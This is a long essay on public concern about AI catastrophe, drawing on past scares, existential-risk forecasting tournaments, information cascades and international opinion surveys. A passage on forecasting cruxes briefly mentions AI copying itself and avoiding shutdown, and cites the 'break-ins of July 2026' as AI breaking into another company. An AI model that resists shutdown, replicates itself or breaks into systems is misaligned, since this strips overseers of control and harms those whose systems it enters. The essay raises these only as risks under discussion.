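Germany's law closing its nuclear plants also outlasted the public fear behind it. In 2022, during the energy crisis, 78% of Germans supported keeping the last plants open until the following summer, but the government extended their operation by only three and a half months. In Japan, public support for nuclear power had reached 53% by March 2022, and utilities had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024, which was possible because they had kept the plants. For anyone who shares Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban on AI, whether a technology is mothballed or dismantled may matter more than how frightened people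 are at the start.

### The epidemic that never came

In February 1976 a 19-year-old recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests showed that about 230 soldiers had caught a pig virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

In 1976, officials were more alarmed about swine flu than the public was. In a Gallup poll late that summer, about half of Americans said they intended to get the vaccine, but only about a fifth did. The virus never spread beyond the army base where it was found. But the vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. About 30 people died, and the government stopped the programme in December after about 45 million vaccinations.

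Even without the programme, there would have been no epidemic, and nobody would have been paralysed by the vaccine. But Ford couldn't know that in March. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1957, which killed about 116,000 Americans, and that vaccination would have halved the deaths. The programme would then have saved more than 1,100 lives on average and caused about 30 deaths. On those assumptions, Ford's decision was a good one, even though it turned out badly.

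Officials made the worse mistake later, when they went ahead with vaccination in October even though the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised them for deciding in a single step both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, with no plan to reconsider. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second cluster of cases. Waiting would have been risky, because influenza can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate, but it would have let officials take the lack of an outbreak into account.

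### A precaution that worked, or one that nobody needed

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States by the Commerce Department's estimate. Some people stockpiled food, but managers and engineers did most of the worrying. As 1999 went on, Gallup found fewer and fewer Americans expecting major problems. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong.

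The quiet New Year in 2000 is only weak evidence about whether the Y2K bug was ever serious, because the repairs may have worked. Suppose that after repairs a quiet New Year was 90% likely if the bug was serious and 99% likely if it was trivial. Someone who began at even odds should end up only 52% confident that it was trivial. The same difficulty affects any successful precaution, because people can see what it cost but not the disaster it prevented.

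Places that did little are much more informative. If a serious bug would have left only a 20% chance of a quiet night there, the same person should be 83% confident after a quiet night that the bug was trivial. Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared late or lightly and had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was wasted, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

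There is also evidence that some of the alarm about Y2K was justified. Engineers found real faults during testing but missed others. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Russia and Italy also depended less on computers than the United States did, and they benefited from repairs that American companies made to software used worldwide. Banks, telephone networks and power companies were probably right to make repairs, while much of the other work was probably excessive.

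### Early 2020

In February 2020, 36% of Americans told Gallup they were worried about catching the coronavirus, and by the first half of March, 60% were. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on January 30, but most Western governments spent the following weeks restricting travel and advising people to wash their hands, while tests were scarce.

Britain's Covid inquiry estimated in November 2025, from modelling, that locking down on March 16, 2020, instead of a week later would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. It added that still earlier and milder measures might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Such estimates rely on guesses about how far people would have changed their behaviour anyway, and some of those saved in spring could have died in a later wave. Taiwan did act early. It began checking passengers from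 Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and recorded seven deaths in all of 2020. But it is an island, and SARS had struck it in 2003, so its officials and public already knew what to fear.

Governments first reacted too little to Covid-19, and then some reacted too much. Because they had waited too long, governments imposed harsher measures, and some closed playgrounds and beaches, where the virus spread poorly, or kept schools shut long after they had better options. Earlier concern might have reduced both errors. Rob Miles expects society to overreact and underreact to AI at the same time, and the pandemic is a precedent for that.

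### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

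Public alarm had almost nothing to do with scientists' decision to regulate their own recombinant DNA research. The possibility of a public reaction did influence them, because they worried that outsiders would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. The alarm came afterwards, most famously in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the mayor held hearings on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory and the city council imposed a moratorium of several months. A board of ordinary residents then studied the question and recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards. Congress considered many bills and passed none.

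The precautions caused little disruption. They delayed some experiments by months and put others under cumbersome rules for a few years. James Watson, who had signed the request for a pause, later called it a mistake, because the danger proved imaginary. Without the rules, probably nothing terrible would have happened. Asilomar is much like the Year 2000 problem in this respect, and it may have a better reputation mainly because the disruption was small and the people who wrote the rules could loosen them.

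### Do frightened people panic?

Officials often hold back warnings for fear of causing panic. In February 2020 President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than a severe flu. In March he told Woodward that he had played it down in public because "I don't want to create a panic."

Sociologists who study disasters have found that people rarely panic, meaning that they lose control and trample others to save themselves. Enrico Quarantelli argued from the 1950s onwards that panic requires unusual conditions, above all the belief that an escape route is closing. Norris Johnson found that most people kept helping one another during a 1977 Kentucky nightclub fire that killed 165 people and a deadly crush at a Cincinnati concert two years later. Survivors of the 2005 London bombings gave similar accounts. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess describe "elite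 panic", in which officials fear public panic so much that they withhold information or overreact themselves.

Groups may be more prone to underreact. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that experiments like this one led her to coin the term "group struck" for the strange ways people behave in groups. If her analogy holds, people may each be taking the others' calm about AI as evidence that there is little to worry about.

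People who think a danger is exaggerated have a reason not to spread alarm, although it would be more useful to argue about the danger itself. Keeping others calm is harder to defend for people who believe the warning, because those others are in danger too and might have done something about it. They might also have done something foolish, such as hoarding food or backing a bad law. That harm has to be weighed against the harm of leaving them uninformed, but once someone mentions "panic", the discussion tends to end before anyone compares the two.

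The research on crowds is of limited use here because it covers emergencies that last minutes or hours, in which people can see the danger. Fear of AI works through elections, markets and legislatures over years, and people can overreact there without panicking. After Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all. About 144,000 people left, mostly in good order. Germany's exit from nuclear power was calmer still, and followed decades of argument and several elections. The rarity of panic is a good reason to tell people the truth, but it doesn't show that the public can't become too concerned.

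### What carries over to AI

In three of the five cases (swine flu, the Year 2000 problem and Asilomar), experts and officials were more alarmed than the public and acted without much pressure from it. Nuclear power is the only case in which public fear clearly drove policy too far. We can therefore learn less from these cases about the best level of public concern than people who cite them tend to assume, and more about how to respond once someone is worried. With the same level of fear, Germany could have closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones, and Ford could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine.

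The lesson people draw from earlier scares depends on which cases they choose. A critic of AI warnings will choose swine flu, and a campaigner will choose COVID-19 or asbestos. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged only four to be genuine false alarms, including the 1976 swine flu scare. Both favour precaution and they used a strict standard for a false alarm, so the true share of false alarms is probably higher. Their count is still better evidence than a handful of famous examples.

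The record of human extinction warnings is biased because only survivors can check it. Every past warning they can check was therefore wrong or premature. A long list of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to distrust the people who made them and their methods, but survivors would have such a list whether or not the danger was real.

AI also differs from these cases, in some ways that support more alarm and in others that support less. The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date and a known repair, and each company could fix its own machines. Advanced AI has none of these advantages. The biologists at Asilomar mostly depended on public grants, so the agency that funded them could enforce the rules, while AI companies have private money and strong competitors. The calculation for Germany could use an average because a country can learn from even a terrible reactor accident, but no one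 would be left to learn from human extinction, so an average can't be used there. On the other hand, engineers had measured the dangers of nuclear power for decades, while forecasts about superintelligence have no comparable measurements to support them.

The Year 2000 comparison between careful and careless countries applies roughly to AI developers. If developers who take few precautions continue to have no more trouble than those who take many, the precautions will look less necessary. But the less careful developers may also have weaker systems, just as Italy had fewer computers, and a weak system's good record is little evidence of how a strong one will behave.

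## What goes wrong if everyone settles on one estimate of the risk?

How worried people should be about advanced AI depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, so agreeing on a probability would settle much of the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about that probability, and both times their views ended almost as far apart as they began. Agreement could also do harm if people reach it by copying one another or splitting the difference, because the resulting number would look more reliable than the evidence justifies.

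### Months of argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The others were mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters, and then each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts for another round. Participants could also earn money by persuading others.

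Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill and produce consensus estimates. The two groups still disagreed at the end. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

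The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Individual answers differed far more than these medians. All but a couple of the AI experts' answers fell between about one in a thousand and near-certainty, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right. The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow written exchanges with near-strangers, and about half of the experts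 dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with 11 experts who were very concerned. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31.

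| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

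The sceptics and the concerned both expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance that it would eventually go badly, but they disagreed by four centuries about when it would take over from people. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned from how often the arrival of a cleverer species has wiped out less clever ones.

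The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds before 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The break-ins of July 2026 were the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said could change their minds, although breaking into another company isn't the same as self-replication.

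Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their earlier estimates had included the risk that people wouldn't worry enough.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which Nick Bostrom co-wrote, cites a proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people must have the same estimates if they start with identical assumptions, and all know one another's current estimates and that everyone is rational. These people started with very different assumptions, so the proof doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between them. Scholars in other fields also tend to still disagree after adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants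 reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

Tournament participants made their last forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the estimates of 3% and 0.38% are too old to quote as their current views.

### One post, many headlines

Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of the risk of human extinction on X on September 9, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The Financial Express pointed out that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's official estimate.

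The number changed as other people repeated it. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into 10%. Her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the words CBS quotes. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* left out the probability and described companies as "knowing" that AI could kill everyone, although the article gave the figure correctly.

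*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's 10% estimate with Coxon's deadline and attributed both to Coxon. Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage in that statement. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over the time left before the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, so changing the deadline more than doubled the implied yearly risk.

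Other outlets reported the number unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted Hubinger at length and compared his figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced a reader's extract from a BBC report about Hubinger's post, so its readers were three steps away from him. Someone who read several of these articles that week still learned only one man's opinion.

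She might also have seen the number elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century. The AI Impacts median for 2024 and the Delphi panel's estimate were also 10%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't show that several experts reached the same answer. If Ord and Hubinger had meant the same outcome, Hubinger's estimate would imply a far higher risk per year.

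### Information cascades

An information cascade forms when people copy earlier judgements instead of adding their own evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that this can happen even if everyone is sensible. Suppose people announce, one after another, whether they think a technology is dangerous. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them.

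If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue suggests otherwise, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again. On these assumptions, one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, and it stays wrong however many people join, because they add no evidence. If a hundred people had voted without hearing each other, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

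Probabilities should be less prone to cascades than yes-or-no answers, because someone with slightly different evidence can give a slightly different number. But people round their estimates to 5% or 10%, which loses much of that information. They also hesitate to give a number far from one they have just read. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. The AI experts' final median of 3% may partly reflect that list, though similar people could have reached similar views without it.

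In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions to test how people are affected by hearing others' estimates. When the students could see one another's answers and revise their own, the answers drew closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident. In a more encouraging 2017 experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues, groups in which everyone had equal influence became more accurate by exchanging estimates, while the results of groups with one central member depended on how good that member's estimate was. News coverage of a single Anthropic scientist looks much more like a group with one central member.

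Experts depend on each other's judgement too. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence. That is reasonable for any one person, but if everyone reasons this way, a few early changes of mind could lead to many more. A forecast can also gain authority as later authors reuse it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes. It adds that they aren't necessarily correct, but a reader who copies only the number will miss that caution.

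### Shared mistakes

Forecasters who have never heard each other's estimates can still make the same mistake, because they trained in the same places or rely on the same assumption. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If N equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

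effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten forecasters at r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a survey of every AI researcher is worth at most two independent opinions. Someone who already has ten such forecasts gains far more from one equally good forecast with unrelated errors than from more forecasts like the first ten. With proper weighting, that one forecast raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2.8. Nobody knows the value of r for estimates of extinction risk, and to measure it researchers would have to compare many forecasts with what happened.

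Combining forecasts can cancel out many individual errors on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

Averaging the forecasts of superforecasters and experts doesn't cancel their errors when both groups err in the same direction. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, so any average of the two would still have been low. Short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't settle on an estimate by adopting that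 of the most accurate forecasters.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This shared background is an obvious source of correlation in the experts' estimates. Other experts may share an error in the opposite direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people skilled in machine learning knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. Not knowing these ideas may make people less concerned, or people who are already unconcerned may see no reason to read about them.

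### The false middle

When two camps can't agree on the risk, averaging their estimates can produce a number that neither supports. If one model of the world gives a 1% risk and another gives 20%, the average is 10.5%. The result also depends on the averaging method. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%, which average to about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. Someone who reports either figure as the middle view has chosen an averaging method without any new evidence about AI.

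A person who thinks the two models equally likely to be right, and has to act at once, should still use the average, 10.5%. In the illustrative model of the trade-off between risk and caution, the best level of concern is then 6.1 out of 10. But if she could first find out which model was right, she would choose 0 for a 1% risk or 8.3 for a 20% risk, and her expected loss would fall from 4.7 to 3.4. If everyone settles on 10.5%, they overlook this potential gain and have no reason to pay for research that would show which model is right.

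People who remember only the average also can't work out how much to change their estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose a worrying test result is 80% likely if the 20% model is right and 20% likely if the 1% model is right. Someone who remembers both models should move from 10.5% to 16.2% if the result appears and to 4.8% if it doesn't.

### Research needs people who disagree

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is sensible for each scientist can be bad for science. Suppose a hundred researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. If they all take the more promising one, it has a 60% chance of success. If 20 of them switch, the chances become 55% for the first approach and 20% for the second, and the chance that at least one works rises to 64%. But nobody will switch if everyone agrees about which approach is better and follows that judgement.

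Kitcher thought that ambition could lead researchers to spread out across approaches. With 20 people on the neglected approach, each has a 1% chance of being the one who succeeds, compared with 0.7% for each of the 80 on the popular approach. Researchers who want credit therefore have a reason to choose the neglected approach, as long as funders will pay for it.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, used computer simulations in 2010 to study how groups of scientists abandon good ideas. His simulated scientists test whichever of two treatments they think is better and share their results. If everyone hears every result immediately, a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. The group is more likely to end up right if news spreads more slowly or its members start with firmer opinions, since either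 keeps the group testing both treatments for longer.

His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of over 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Zollman called the useful kind of diversity "transient" because a group that never agrees can't act on what it has learned. When the scientists in his model both communicated slowly and held very firm opinions, they often disagreed for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that slower communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the evidence is thin or the options are nearly equal. Estimating the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet seems to be a hard problem of this kind.

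The adversarial collaboration suggests that agreeing on one estimate of the risk could narrow research, though people who share an estimate can still study different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. If either side had converted the other, some of those questions might have lost their supporters, and we would then know less about whether the agreed estimate was right.

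### The climate panel's missing ice

Hundreds of scientists summarise climate research for governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has more experience of seeking consensus than any body concerned with AI. The panel's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The scientists couldn't agree on how to model rapid changes in how the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets flow, so they left any future speeding-up out of the range. The previous report had given 9 to 88 centimetres. The two ranges were calculated differently, but a reader who compared them could easily conclude that the worst case had become milder.

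That year Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the search for consensus had led the panel to understate what it didn't know. They wrote that governments already accepted that the climate was warming and now needed a full account of the uncertainty, including the extreme outcomes that matter most for planning. The panel did state in its report that the range left out these changes in ice flow and that 59 centimetres wasn't an upper limit, but the numbers were easier to repeat than this warning.

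The IPCC later changed its approach. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. An expert body that tried to agree on a probability of AI catastrophe would face a harder version of the same problem, because it would be estimating the extreme outcome itself, with weaker evidence than there is about ice sheets.

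### The case for agreement

Visible disagreement has drawbacks too. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and fossil fuel companies later used the same method against climate science. Expert estimates of AI risk range from almost zero to near-certainty, so a minister who prefers to do nothing can always cite an expert who thinks the risk is low.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives another reason to converge. If several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If they all follow one shared judgement of the same quality, the mistake can happen only once, so the chance is 10%. Correlated errors therefore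 lower the risk of a dangerous release, even though they make an average of estimates less informative. It may be best for experts to keep disagreeing while companies follow a common rule about release.

Messages about scientific agreement also change some beliefs. In the largest test, published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They had 10,527 participants, from online samples that don't represent whole populations. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. Its effect on worry, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from zero, and it didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of the scientists call climate change a crisis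 made the message no more effective.

The result gives limited support to the hope that an agreed p(doom) would move the public. Telling people about the near-unanimous agreement among climate scientists changed their worry very little, and AI researchers have no such agreement about the probability of extinction. Campaigners could accurately point to agreement about priorities instead. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement, with no probability attached, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

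People with very different estimates of the risk sometimes still agree on what to do. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Governments could act on this agreement without waiting for the two sides to settle on a number.

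### Publishing more than one number

The simplest remedy is to publish a range. When readers see the spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey beside its median of 10%, they can tell that the median isn't a consensus. In experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that putting a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly. Those figures were about matters such as unemployment, though, where the range reflected uncertain measurement rather than disagreement among experts. If everyone shares a mistake, a range can also be too narrow at both ends, as the sea-level projection was.

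Conditional estimates, which give the risk on a stated assumption, make it easier to see where people disagree. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so timing explains part of the gap, and most of it must come from what each group expects to happen after such systems exist.

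Stating what an estimate assumes about policy would be even more useful. The three participants who lowered their estimates because people had begun to worry might have given a steadier answer if asked how high the risk would be without further safeguards. That would also reduce the circularity of telling people to relax because of an estimate that already assumes they won't. But these conditions are easily lost. Maxwell's summary added one that Hubinger hadn't stated, and other writers could just as easily omit a condition he did state.

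Reasons are the hardest of these remedies to fit into a headline, but the only one that exposes a cascade. If ten people base their estimates on the same argument, readers have only one argument to weigh, even if the percentages differ. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. New evidence can change an estimate that rests on a factual premise, but it can't settle whether permanent disempowerment should count as a catastrophe. Averaging estimates from people who define "catastrophe" differently gives a number with no clear meaning.

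These remedies work best if forecasters write down an estimate and their reasons for it before they see anyone else's, then discuss them and publish the versions from before and after the discussion. The tournament did the first part, which is how we know that its participants hardly changed their estimates. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety this year will still need a single figure. It can average the published estimates, as long as it keeps the individual estimates too.

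## How and why does concern about AI differ between countries?

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, so polls of them are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. An international agreement to slow AI down would need the consent of governments whose citizens are much less worried than Americans.

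### What the large surveys found

Those two figures are the highest and lowest among the 25 countries covered in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a panel in Australia. It surveyed 5,023 Americans in June. Italy tied with the United States at 50%, followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). The next lowest after South Korea were India (19%) and Israel (21%).

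Countries differ in how much worry about AI people feel alongside their interest in it. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country, even Israel, where it was highest at 29%.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers far more of the world. In 2021 its interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports answers from 125,000 people in 121 countries, of whom 39% said help and 28% said harm. Tanzanians were among the most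 pessimistic, with 62% expecting harm. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected help and 13% expected harm.

That is still the poll's newest result on AI, so the widest survey of opinion on the subject predates ChatGPT. Gallup dropped the question from the 2023 and 2025 editions, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025).

Ipsos asks every year whether products and services that use AI make people nervous. In the latest edition, 50% of people said yes on average across 32 countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous and only 29% were excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that Asians and Latin Americans are more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks. In the 2024 edition, 83% of Chinese respondents did, compared with 36% of Dutch respondents.

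Nervousness and optimism about AI can rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who felt nervous also rose, to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). India had the sharpest increase, 14 points in a year, so a country's place in these rankings can change quickly.

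The fourth large study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured trust in AI using online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with 57% willing in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country.

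| Survey | People and countries | What people judged | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | 33,000 adults, 25 countries, 2025 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | More concerned: United States and Italy 50%, South Korea 16% |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation | 125,000 people, 121 countries, 2021 | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people here? | Harm: Tanzania 62%, Eastern Asia 13% |
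| Ipsos | 32 countries, 2026 | Do products using AI make you nervous? | Average 50%, Britain 62% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,000 people, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Willingness to trust AI systems | Emerging economies 57%, advanced 39% |

A country can rank high for concern in one survey and high for hope in another. Brazil came fourth for concern in Pew's survey, but it was also among the four most hopeful countries in a 2026 poll by Public First, which asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report that Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. A Brazilian who expects AI to make the country richer but dreads its effect on her own work could have contributed to both results.

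### Worry about catastrophe

Those questions don't measure how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone can be nervous about AI for other reasons, such as getting bad medical advice from a chatbot. The large international survey series include no questions about extinction, so evidence about that fear comes from smaller surveys or less direct questions.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) comes closest to measuring concern about advanced AI risk, because it reports how serious people think the dangers of AI are. Among Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards, 40% in both the United States and India called the dangers "very serious", compared with 24% in Germany, 13% in China and 12% in Japan. Some may have had unemployment or fraud in mind, and older people may think differently.

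Countries rank very differently on this question than on Pew's.

| Country | More concerned than excited (all adults, Pew) | Dangers "very serious" (Generation Z, GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Spain | 39% | 20% |
| France | 35% | 18% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% |
| Sweden | 31% | 18% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% |
| Germany | 29% | 24% |
| Japan | 28% | 12% |
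| India | 19% | 40% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with only ten countries. The extreme cases are Italy, where people are as uneasy as Americans about AI in daily life but few young people think it very dangerous, and India, where there is less unease but more young people think AI very dangerous. Age probably explains part of this, since older adults are more concerned than younger ones in most countries. In Greece, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report concern among 59% of those aged 50 and over and 18% of those under 35. Even so, a country's general nervousness about AI is a poor measure of its fear of disaster.

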